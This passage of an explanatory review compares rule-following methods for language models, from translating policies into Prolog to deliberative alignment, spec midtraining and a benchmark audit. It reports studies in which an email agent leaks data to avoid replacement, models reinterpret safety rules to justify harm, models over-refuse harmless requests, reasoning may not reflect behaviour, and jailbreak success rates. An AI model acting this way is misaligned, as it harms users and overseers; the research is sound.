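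In another test, Jurayj and colleagues gave the models a human-written Prolog version of the statute, along with the five most similar cases and their Prolog translations, so the models had to translate only the facts of the new case. Ordinary chat models did better than reasoning models here, although the reasoning models had been better at answering directly and at writing the whole program. A model's skill at long reasoning matters less when a correct program does the inference.

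### Training Qwen2.5-32B on the same problems

To compare training methods, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to write Prolog, using problems outside the hard subsets. For SFT, they used reference programs, mostly written by OpenAI's o3, and kept only those that gave the accepted answer. Xiao and Cai later found that some of these programs reach that answer through faulty reasoning.

The next stage was DPO, with the reference program as the better answer in each pair and one from the untrained model as the worse. The last stage was a variant of GRPO. A program earned 1 if its output was correct. A program that crashed earned up to 0.2, according to how many of its named conditions matched those in the reference program:

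0.2 × |G ∩ R| / |G ∪ R|,

where G is the set of conditions in the generated program and R the set in the reference. The table gives scores on the hard subsets, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Training | Baggage (%) | Tax bills (%) | Tax claims (F1) | Immigration (F1) | Housing (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 1.3 | 29.1 | 10.3 | 35.1 |
| SFT | 53.5 | 1.3 | 41.6 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
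| SFT, then DPO | 58.0 | 4.1 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 44.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 55.2 | 5.4 | 44.0 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 60.4 | 4.8 | 54.0 | 46.4 | 43.0 |

SFT made by far the largest difference on baggage fees. The interval for the untrained model ends at about 24%, and the one for SFT starts at about 43%. The published results don't establish that either of the later stages, DPO or GRPO, improved on SFT. With SFT alone the interval runs from 43% to 65%, and with all three stages from 50% to 71%, so each score lies inside the other's interval. The same is true for tax claims, where the score rose 12 points. Comparing the models problem by problem might detect a smaller difference than these intervals can.

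Even after training, the model needed worked examples in the prompt to handle baggage fees. Without them, no version of the model wrote correct programs for more than 0.3% of the baggage problems. SFT seems mainly to have taught it to adapt an example. The trained model was also far behind o3, which scored 90.8% with examples and no special training. On tax claims, the untrained Qwen model scored 62.8 when it answered directly, better than any trained version did by writing code.

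On tax bills, no combination of training and prompt reached 10%. This is weak evidence against RL as a method, because the set-up put it at a disadvantage. GRPO stopped each attempt at 1,024 tokens. The reference programs average 945 tokens for all the tax bills and 1,236 for the hard ones, so many correct programs probably would not have fitted. Each group also had only five attempts. Before GRPO, the model without examples wrote correct programs for 1.4% of the hard tax bills, and at that rate only about 7% of groups would contain a success. The actual share was probably higher, because the training problems were generally easier.

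The reward was flawed because a program that ran but gave the wrong total scored 0, while one that crashed could score up to 0.2. In a group with no correct program, GRPO would therefore have made crashes more likely and programs that ran less likely. A better reward might give partial credit for correct intermediate results, such as filing status or taxable income.

### Translating the policy once

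In DeonticBench, the model writes the rules out again for every case, so each case is a new chance to get them wrong. A company with a fixed policy could translate it once and reuse the program. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, describe such a system, which works in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 translates the policy into an answer set program, a relative of Prolog that handles default rules well, and drafts a form that lists the facts the program needs.
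2. When a case arrives, a cheaper model fills in the form. It never sees the policy.
3. A solver combines the facts with the program.
4. Fixed code turns the result into a decision, such as an amount in dollars.

They tested it in August 2026 on the three RuleArena domains and on a set of workplace conduct rules. In the table, "prompt" means the better of the results with and without a worked example. The token counts are for a prompt without the example.

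| Rules | GPT-OSS-120B, prompt (%) | GPT-OSS-120B, program (%) | Granite-4.1 8B, prompt (%) | Granite-4.1 8B, program (%) | Tokens per case, prompt | Tokens per case, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage | 38 | 100 | 1 | 61 | 11,684 | 1,175 |
| Tax | 10 | 31 | 0 | 31 | 9,816 | 4,143 |
| NBA transactions | 25 | 48 | 32 | 36 | 21,846 | 2,879 |
| Workplace conduct | 95 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 502 | 975 |

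The baggage result is the best case for this approach. A strong model translated the policy into a program once, and with that program GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, got all 300 totals right using about a tenth of the tokens. The researchers then reworded each case in six ways, for instance by adding distractions or making the customer sound frustrated. Accuracy with the program was still 98%, while accuracy with the policy in the prompt fell from 38% to 27%.

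The comparison put prompting at a disadvantage, though, because the prompted models wrote an average of only 63 tokens per baggage problem and 28 per tax problem, which is hardly enough to show their working. The claim that the system beats ordinary code generation is weaker still. For baggage fees, Nair and colleagues quote the DeonticBench scores for code generated without examples, which reach 40%, but leave out the scores with examples, which reach 91% for o3 on a harder selection of problems.

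The tax result shows the risk of translating the rules into a program only once. Four models of very different sizes filled in the form, and all four scored exactly 31% overall, with identical scores of 58%, 28% and 7% at the three levels of difficulty. Differences in how well they extracted the facts evidently did not change the number of correct answers, so using a stronger model to fill in the form would not have helped. The limit must lie in something the four had in common, most likely the program itself, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their translations have known gaps.

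The program did not consistently help on workplace conduct. The rules there are short, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, and the hard part is judging whether a message describes a breach. The model makes that judgement when it fills in the form, before the solver starts.

The solver found that the baggage policy permitted two or three different totals for 94 of the 300 problems, because the price depends on which bags count as free. Nair and colleagues had to add an instruction to choose the cheapest total, a convention that DeonticBench conveys through its worked examples. A model that answers directly might choose any of the permitted totals without indicating that there were others.

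When the airline raises its oversize surcharge to $175, it can edit one number in the program without changing the models. Adding an exception for musical instruments takes more work, because someone has to write the rule, extend the form so that the model records whether a bag is an instrument, and test how the exception interacts with the other rules. If a model instead writes a new program for each case, the airline only has to edit the policy text and the worked examples.

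### Bad programs and bad inputs

When a reusable program gives a wrong total, the error can be in the program or in its inputs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PricingLogic*, separated the two by comparing generated code with human-written code. They collected 42 pricing policies from travel agencies and wrote 300 booking requests. Prices depend on factors such as group size, the share of students or pensioners, and where the visitors come from. In the code version, the model writes a Python calculator for each policy, then reads each request, chooses which calculators to use and supplies their inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct prices for bookings without package deals.

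| Model and difficulty | Prompt | Model's own code | Human-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, simple | 91.7 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium | 76 | 80 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, challenging | 52.5 | 60 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, simple | 86.7 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medium | 40 | 68 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, challenging | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, simple | 63.3 | 66.7 | 15 |

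On requests of medium difficulty, replacing Qwen2.5-32B's calculators with correct, human-written code raised its score by another 24 points, so the model's calculators must have contained many errors. On challenging requests, the correct code barely helped any model. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.5 points, which is one request out of 40. The models were failing to work out what to enter, for example which customer category applies to a mixed group of 40 people. They did worse on package deals, and Claude Sonnet 4 priced only 42.5% of the challenging ones correctly even with its own code.

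The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did much worse with correct, human-written calculators than with its own code. The human-written calculators covered unusual cases and so required more inputs than the model could supply. All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones should make fewer errors of both kinds.

Small errors in the inputs can also have large effects. In one tax case that Nair and colleagues examined, Granite-4.1 8B copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114. The solver carried the $200 error through two calculations, and the final amount was wrong by $1,956. In a baggage case, the same model recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as domestic.

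### When the translation misstates the rule

The main objection to generated code is that the translation can change the rule without anyone noticing. The solver then applies the wrong rule without error, and the result looks more trustworthy than a model's guess. Tests on tidy logic puzzles don't reveal this problem, because the rules are already close to code. In *PrologMCP* (2026), both reasoning models and translation into Prolog were perfectly accurate on such puzzles, however many steps they required.

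Legal text is harder to translate into code correctly. *Know Your Limits* (2026) describes translations that added assumptions with no basis in the source, such as an obligation that outlasts a contract. About a quarter of Claude's programs in that study contained errors, but most were technical faults that a computer can detect. Errors are more dangerous when the code still runs. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model translated a handful of rules. For three of them, the code ran and looked plausible but misstated the rule's meaning, and the researchers noticed only when they were preparing the paper.

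*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) presents a way to check translations of rules into logic without a correct translation to compare against. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and then translates the English into logic again. A solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, a model tries to identify which of the three translations went wrong and repairs it. The researchers tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. By a separate automatic measure, changes of meaning were 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed the equivalence test as among those that passed.

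Passing the test doesn't prove that a translation is right, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, because both versions can contain the same mistake. Suppose a model reads the airline's 62-inch limit as a limit on the longest side. It might write that mistake into the program, describe the program accurately in English and repeat the mistake in the second program. The solver would then find the two programs equivalent. A test case with a known answer would expose the error. For the member whose second bag weighs 55 lb and measures 65 inches in total, the program would return $150 instead of the correct $200.

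## Which method makes models keep to safety rules?

Most safety rules are hard to turn into a program, because applying them takes judgement more than calculation. A rule against helping with crime, for example, doesn't specify how much a model can tell someone who asks how thieves steal cars. Some users also write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules.

A model can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Researchers call the second failure overrefusal. They measure the first with the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that get a compliant answer. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero, so the rate means little without a test on harmless requests.

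### How deliberative alignment works

Until late 2024, developers mostly used written safety rules to label training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model makes those judgements using written principles. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a variant in which rules help to score the answers. In each case, the model learns from the labels or scores without being shown the rules. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), models therefore have to infer the rules from examples, which uses data inefficiently and leaves them with a poorly defined boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests.

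Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and its other early reasoning models, teaches the model the text of the rules. It has six steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Collect prompts that raise safety questions and sort them by category, such as privacy or hate speech.
3. Give the model each prompt together with the part of the specification for that category. It writes a chain-of-thought that refers to the rules, then an answer.
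4. Have a judge model that can read the specification score the results, and discard the poor ones.
5. Remove the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples.
6. Apply RL, again with a judge that can read the specification.

Let x be the user's prompt, s the relevant part of the specification, z the chain-of-thought and y the answer. In step 3, the original model p₀ draws z and y from

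p₀(z, y | s, x),

and step 5 trains the new model p to reduce

−log p(z, y | x).

The specification s appears only in the first expression, so the trained model has to recall the rules from its weights to reproduce reasoning that refers to them. Companies that train models to internalise business policies rely on the same idea. The method requires people to write the specification, but not to write or label any of the answers.

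### What SFT and RL each contribute

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 model resisted more of the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and was better at answering the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest. Refusing more often can't explain both results. But o1 was the only reasoning model of the four, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of safety training from that of reasoning in general.

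An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a method and test what remains, is better suited to that. According to the introduction to OpenAI's paper, reproduced in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, the ablations showed that supervising the reasoning gives the model a strong starting tendency, and RL then refines how it reasons about safety. Similarly, in *SE-Bench*, RL could improve the use of new material only after SFT had put it into the weights.

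Tests on Google's Gemini models suggest that SFT can produce most of a model's safe behaviour. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only pretraining and SFT scored much like the production versions on a range of safety tests. These results give little evidence about which SFT data matter, and SFT may contribute more or less at other companies. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), an early study of open models, tried prompting, SFT, DPO and RL, and concluded that methods that encourage a model to analyse the request carefully improved safety.

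### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier training taught models to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend. When they gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, it answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

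The new training keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment but changes what each one teaches. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the RL stage, one reward model scores how well the answer follows the policy, s, and another scores how helpful it is, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

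r = h × s.

Suppose a detailed and dangerous answer scores h = 1 and s = 0, a curt refusal h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general answer h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. A reward based only on correct refusal would have favoured the curt refusal.

The formula also lets a gain in one score offset a loss in the other. An answer with a minor violation might score h = 0.9 and s = 0.8, earning 0.72, more than the fully compliant general answer. SpecBench, by contrast, gives zero for any breach of a safety rule. If a rule allows no exceptions, even a minor violation would have to reduce the safety score to zero.

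To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and similar other post-training data. Human reviewers then compared the two versions' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from a random sample of 2,000, and did the same for o3 and GPT-5.

| Comparison | Safe answers, refusal training (%) | Safe answers, safe completions (%) | Judged more helpful, refusal training (%) | Judged more helpful, safe completions (%) |
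|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87 | 90 | 30 | 53 |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85 | 90 | 32 | 56 |

The remaining failures were also milder. Reviewers rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe in the controlled pair, and half as many for GPT-5 as for o3. In a separate automated test on dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

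The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so they rated what seemed safe to them rather than whether the model followed the written rules. An automatic grader did check the policy, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. It rated the controlled model safer on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. In the same test, the gain in helpfulness on malicious requests was more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest score on that scale by definition, so some of the gain comes from how the researchers defined helpfulness.

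OpenAI also rewrote its rule on illicit behaviour. The old rule depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one depends on whether the answer would meaningfully help with it. A model can now describe common methods of car theft in broad terms. The difference between o3 and GPT-5 therefore comes partly from the changed specification and partly from a stronger model. The controlled comparison shows that the choice of what to reward matters, but not how much RL adds, because both models in it went through SFT and RL.

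### Teaching the specification before fine-tuning

Refusing harmful requests is only part of safety. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that deliberative alignment works well for everyday content rules, but argues that it can only help a model that already shares its developers' aims, because a model with other aims would use the extra reasoning to pursue them. He also worries that a model that helps to judge its own training could entrench an early mistake, since people check the results only after the training loop.

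*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour closer to this concern. In its tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. It can prevent this only by doing harm, for instance by leaking confidential data.

Their method, developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on varied generated documents that discuss the specification and the reasons for it. It is then fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour. Liu and colleagues used the same order for business policies, with continued pretraining followed by SFT, but here the documents are meant to determine what lesson the model draws from the examples.

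In a toy experiment, researchers wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences, one by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences but did not alone convey either broader preference. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

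For the email agent, the specification explained how fear of replacement can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations, unlike the tests. The main comparison was with SFT on chains-of-thought, modelled on the SFT stage of deliberative alignment. The table shows the average rate of harmful behaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
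|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68 | 54 |
| SFT with chains-of-thought | 48 | 14 |
| Model spec midtraining, then SFT | 5 | 7 |

The competing method lacked the RL stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, so the result does not show that midtraining beats the full method. Midtraining's advantage also depends on how much fine-tuning data there is. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, adding midtraining matched SFT on chains-of-thought with about a tenth of the examples, but with enough examples both methods brought the rate so close to zero that the test could not show which was better. Midtraining itself used 41 million tokens of documents, which have to be generated, though not written by hand. It looks most useful to a developer with few good demonstrations or a model that reasons poorly.

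The same researchers used midtraining to compare ways of writing a specification with the same five core rules. One version gave only the rules, another also explained the reasons for each, and a third split each rule into many detailed ones to match the length of the version with reasons. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour.

Explanations did more than added detail to prevent what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B's rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero. These results support explaining safety rules, but they don't show that explanations can replace precise wording, because every version kept the core rules.

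### Detailed codes and worked cases

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained with deliberative alignment learns more from a detailed safety code or from a short code with worked cases. They compared the detailed code to statutes and the worked cases to court precedents. A rule against generating cyberattacks might stop a model from helping a teacher whose students will practise on a website built for the purpose, while a precedent could show why that request is acceptable.

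The researchers first put the code or the cases in the prompt and told the model to reason about them. Then they removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of either reasoning about the code, reasoning about cases, or flat refusals. Llama 3 8B is an ordinary chat model and Deepthought-8B a reasoning model, both from 2024. The table gives the success rates of two published attack methods, PAIR and PAP.

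| Method | Llama, PAIR (%) | Llama, PAP (%) | Deepthought, PAIR (%) | Deepthought, PAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 44 | 19 | 84 | 49 |
| Detailed code in the prompt | 78 | 62 | 56 | 27 |
| Short code and cases in the prompt | 72 | 56 | 48 | 20 |
| SFT on flat refusals | 37 | 9 | 51 | 6 |
| SFT on reasoning about the code | 38 | 15 | 80 | 40 |
| SFT on reasoning about cases | 30 | 12 | 79 | 31 |

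Whether rules in the prompt helped depended on the model. They made Llama much easier to attack and Deepthought much harder. The larger Llama 3 70B also became more vulnerable with the detailed code in its prompt. In Jin and colleagues' examples, the smaller Llama reasoned about the code, misjudged the request and granted it. This fits the earlier finding that telling ordinary chat models to think step by step can lower their compliance with rules. However, one reasoning model is too few to establish that training in reasoning explains the difference.

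The results also allow a fairly direct comparison between reading the rules at answer time and learning them in training. Deepthought resisted attacks better with the detailed code in its prompt than after SFT on reasoning about that kind of code, while Llama resisted them better after SFT. SFT on 500 examples is far less training than OpenAI would use, so the result for Deepthought reflects only a small amount of this training.

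Cases did better than the detailed code in every column, by 1 to 9 points. They were also paired with a much shorter code, so the gain might come as much from removing the long list of rules as from adding cases. Among the three kinds of SFT, flat refusals gave the lowest attack success rate in three of the four columns but made the models refuse many harmless requests. Putting the detailed code in the prompt also made all three models less helpful on safe requests.

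These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found that more detailed rules helped, but the settings differ a good deal. Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter models learned the rules from a large body of documents, while the 8-billion-parameter models were given either a long code with each request or 500 examples. In both studies, a bare list of rules was not the best way to teach the models.

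Jin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model on reasoning it writes itself, guided by a short code and cases. Every training request is one that the model should refuse, so it could earn the reward for a correct decision by refusing everything. To discourage this, they penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They report lower harmfulness and fewer unnecessary refusals, with little loss on mathematics and general knowledge.

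Prompting can also be a useful alternative to safety training that makes a model refuse too much. In a small student experiment, a system prompt (a developer's standing instruction placed before the user's message) brought one version of DeepSeek-R1 within 5% of a safety-tuned version's refusal rate on toxic requests. The safety-tuned version refused harmless requests two to ten times as often as the prompted one, and it refused at least 98% of the harder harmless requests.

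The experiment was too small to show whether a few sentences, eight principles or thirty lines of rules work best, and the two models were built on different base models. It also used plain requests instead of jailbreaks. For a service whose users don't want to attack it, a prompt could well be the better choice. Jin and colleagues' results from testing with attacks show why the same prompt may be inadequate for a public chatbot.

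### Passing the method on to other models

OpenAI's reasoning model writes its own training examples, but developers of smaller models often use examples from a stronger "teacher" model. *Beyond SFT* (2025) lists several projects that fine-tune models on long chains-of-thought with safety annotations. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested how well safety transfers from teacher to student, using seven reasoning models as teachers and six ordinary chat models of up to 14 billion parameters as students.

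Larger teacher models were safer, but the students trained on their reasoning were not reliably safer. The gap remained after a further round of reinforcement learning with GRPO. Smaller teachers did more damage to students' general ability. Qwen2.5-14B lost between 48% and 57% of its score on tests of mathematics and knowledge after training on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A developer therefore has to test the student as well as check the teacher's safety record.

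The students were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests produced mostly safe answers but also some unsafe ones. The unsafe answers resembled what the student would have produced before training. The researchers measured this by running each answer through both the trained student and its original version and comparing the internal vectors at the last token. To reduce unsafe answers, they generate eight answers and keep the one whose two vectors have the lowest cosine similarity, because it is furthest from the old behaviour. Using one fixed layer of the network, this method cut attack success rates on three benchmarks by 28% to 35% after SFT and by 22% to 48% after RL.

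The researchers understate the drawbacks by calling them minimal. Generating eight answers takes about eight times as much computing as generating one, and scores after SFT fell by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a knowledge test. The remedy is less important than the finding that neither SFT nor RL had removed the old behaviour, at least in these small models, which the researchers trained by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Fuller training might remove more of it.

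### Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

Deliberative alignment assumes that a model which reasons correctly about the rules will act on its conclusion. A model might instead write sound reasoning about the policy but reach its answer in some other way. Training would then improve the written reasoning more than the behaviour, and an auditor would learn little from reading it. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an essay published a month after OpenAI's paper, responds to this objection by arguing that current models do depend on their written reasoning.

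Some experiments suggest that a model's reasoning affects its answer and isn't only for show. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the safety rules partway through the reasoning of Qwen3 models, the answers became safer. Mowshowitz notes that o1 resisted jailbreaks somewhat better when it had more compute for reasoning. But a chain-of-thought can affect the answer without being faithful, because it can leave out something else that affected the answer.

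Sound-looking reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer. The student models that Pathmanathan and Huang trained still tended to reason about the request when their final answer was unsafe. Demonstrations of good reasoning are also not the only way to teach a safety rule. In the midtraining experiments, training on documents about the specification followed by SFT on answers alone produced less harmful behaviour than SFT on chains-of-thought without those documents.

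Developers may even have a reason to avoid such demonstrations. Many hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, and a model trained to write approved reasoning might write it regardless of what it does next. Li and colleagues suggest that midtraining could help keep reasoning informative by reducing the need to train on it. GPT-5's recipe partly avoids such training. Its RL rewards depend only on the prompt and the final answer, so RL doesn't directly reward reasoning for sounding compliant, but the SFT stage still trains the model to imitate reasoning about the policy.

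The importance of this objection depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants fewer harmful answers can count them without trusting the model's reasoning, but the reasoning must be faithful if the goal is to explain a refusal to a customer or predict what the model will do in an untested situation.

### From safety rules to long procedures

These safety experiments tested how models behave, and none asked a model to calculate a tax bill or follow a chain of clauses through a handbook. There are reasons to expect weaker results on those tasks.

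A safety decision has only a few possible outcomes, so a model can often reach the right one by remembering the gist of a rule. Company procedures can require an exact fee, and a model that only partly remembers a $150 oversize surcharge can't work out the amount by reasoning. The rules for company procedures also depend on one another more than safety rules do. In deliberative alignment, the developer knows each training prompt's category and supplies the part of the specification written for it. A company procedure may draw on several distant sections of a handbook, and all of them would have to be in the prompt when the model writes its training examples.

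Refusal is also less useful as a fallback. Declining a doubtful request usually satisfies a safety rule, but an agent that declines to issue a refund the policy requires breaks the policy. Training that rewards caution could therefore make a customer-service agent less compliant, as it seems to have done to the early chat models Mu and colleagues tested. OpenAI's change from refusals to safe completions reduces this problem for safety rules, but it still rewards a model for being as helpful as the rules allow, not for carrying out a fixed procedure.

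Rule changes are another obstacle. *LLMs之o3* reproduces an introduction and discussion in which OpenAI's researchers expect their policies to keep evolving. Each revision means retraining, which is tolerable for a company that releases new models several times a year and does not constantly revise its safety policy.

The order of training carries over to other tasks better than the size of the gains does. A similar sequence, ending in RL, worked best in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, but on the deepest decision trees written in words, the trained model still fell well short of a prompted Claude 4 Sonnet. Safety training can leave the specification out of the prompt because a rough memory of it is often enough, but on a long procedure, a capable model that can read the text still has the advantage.

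## Do the benchmark scores measure rule-following?

Nearly every comparison of these methods counts how often a model's answer matches one that the benchmark accepts. A model that follows the rules can still be marked wrong if the accepted answer or the scoring program is wrong. A model can also misapply a rule and be marked correct, for example by ignoring the overweight surcharge in the invented baggage policy but still reaching the correct answer of $200.

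In a November 2026 audit, Xiao and Cai looked for both problems in nine public benchmarks. They chose benchmarks where a model applies a supplied policy to a case and where they could inspect the inputs, code or scorers. The nine include RuleArena, DeonticBench, the tax questions in LegalBench, and tests on bankruptcy, government guidance and office work.

A problem counted as a defect only if the report of it identified the faulty component, gave a complete example, included a control test or a trace to the source, and stated the effect on scoring. An accepted answer was corrected only when the right one followed from what the model could see. Otherwise, the case was left unresolved.

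### Wrong reference answers

RuleArena's tax problems follow the US income tax form. On line 22, the taxpayer subtracts credits from tax and enters zero if the result is negative. In one problem the subtraction gives

7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090,

so line 22 should be 0. The taxpayer's other taxes exceed the payments already made by $703, which makes the amount owed 0 + 703 = $703. The program that produced the reference answers omitted the zero rule. It calculated −1,090 + 703 = −387, a refund of $387, so a model that followed the form lost the mark. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers: 3 at the easiest level, 11 at the middle one and 13 at the hardest.

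OpenExempt, a benchmark on how much property a bankrupt person can protect from creditors, contradicts itself. For one $8,200 car, it lists $4,450 as the most that one provision can protect, but its final answer uses that provision to protect the full $8,200. Later tasks give the model the lower figure as a step already solved.

Xiao and Cai tested how such steps affect a model's answers, using 69 cases with added assumptions that made the right answer definite. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 got 50 right with the published steps, 68 with corrected steps and all 69 with no steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemma 4 31B got only three or four cases wrong with the published steps, and also got all 69 right with no steps. Including a wrong worked step in a prompt can therefore make a model less accurate than including none.

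### Faulty programs that reach the right answer

One of the reference programs in DeonticBench contains two errors that cancel each other out. The statute allows $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent, so Alice, who supports her father, Bob, should get $4,000. The program leaves out Alice's own allowance but counts Bob twice, which also makes $4,000. When Xiao and Cai removed only the duplicate, the allowance fell to $2,000 and the tax rose from $25,055.08 to $25,675.08. The same logic would give no allowance to a taxpayer without dependents.

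Another program correctly confirms that a couple with a taxable income of $42,876 owes $7,208. But it omits the lower income limits of some tax brackets, so it can also derive bills of $5,820 and $964 for the same couple. The check passes because it tests only whether $7,208 is one of the results.

The audit found discrepancies in 20 of the 618 tax and immigration programs it screened. All 618 gave answers that the benchmark's scoring rule accepts, so checking the final answer would have caught none of these discrepancies.

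### Faulty scorers

LegalBench's scorer for tax amounts deletes decimal points before it reads a number. In one case, the reference answer was $259,487 and Gemma answered $259,487.13, which the scorer read as 25,948,713. It accepts a whole number p for a reference answer r when

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1,

so it allows an error of about 10%, but Gemma's answer appeared to be 100 times too large. The scorer would have accepted $2,594.87, which really is 100 times too small. When the correct tax is zero, p would have to lie between 0.09 and 0.11, so no whole number can pass. Four of the 96 test cases have a correct answer of zero.

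Other scorers check too little. In a task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, an agent has to tell three managers what their equipment requests cost and whether each fits a $10,000 budget. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that stated the expected totals but reversed all three budget judgments, and the scorer gave them full marks. In WorkArena++, another office-work benchmark, one rule allows at most an hour between consecutive requests, but the scorer allows 24 hours.

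### Accepted answers that the text does not support

Sometimes the input doesn't contain enough information to justify the accepted answer. One LegalBench question is whether a taxpayer owes $24,056 under a particular section, but the supplied extract stops just before the tax rates. PolicyGuardBench, in which a model judges whether an agent broke a policy, gives opposite labels to some identical inputs, so any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input must mismatch at least 61 of the 11,545 test labels.

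RuleArena's baggage problems are scored on the convention that the free bags are those that give the lowest total, but the baggage policy doesn't state this. A model can therefore apply every stated fee correctly and still be marked wrong. Worked examples that reveal the convention raise scores partly by supplying the missing rule.

τ-bench has similar trouble. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks for which the policy does not settle on a single correct action. A later release of the benchmark revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven, but left the ambiguous policy wording in place. It now expects the agent to permit a workaround in one task and refuse it in another, although the same clause governs both. According to *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, the revised τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks and its method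 of combining scores overestimates some models.

### Scores after correction

Xiao and Cai then rescored three recent models without changing their answers. They corrected only the zero rule for RuleArena, and how the scorer reads decimals and zeros for LegalBench. ConditionalQA asks questions about government guidance, and its scorer had ignored any question for which a model submitted no valid answer. The corrected version counts those questions as failures.

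| Model | RuleArena tax, out of 300 | LegalBench tax, out of 96 | ConditionalQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 → 224 | 8 → 91 | 58.6 → 58.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 → 261 | 9 → 87 | 52.3 → 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 → 220 | 8 → 88 | 58.0 → 47.2 |

Most of the gain on LegalBench came from keeping the decimal point. Current models' answers on that test were usually within 10% of the right amount, but the original scores would have made it look as if the models could hardly calculate tax. On RuleArena, 48 of the 61 newly accepted answers explicitly applied the zero rule, so those models had lost marks for following the form.

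The corrections don't explain all the low scores in earlier studies. RuleArena has 100 tax problems at each level, so restoring the zero rule could raise o1-preview's 2024 score on the hardest ones from 19% to 32% at most. The reusable tax program that Nair and colleagues tested scored 31%, and the 27 wrong references could account for at most 9 points of its shortfall. The tax bills in DeonticBench come from the same collection as LegalBench's, but Dou and colleagues use a different scorer, so the decimal error doesn't affect their results. The audit left out DeonticBench's housing questions, on which every model scored below chance, so it can't show whether faulty reference answers contributed to those scores.

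### Small differences between methods

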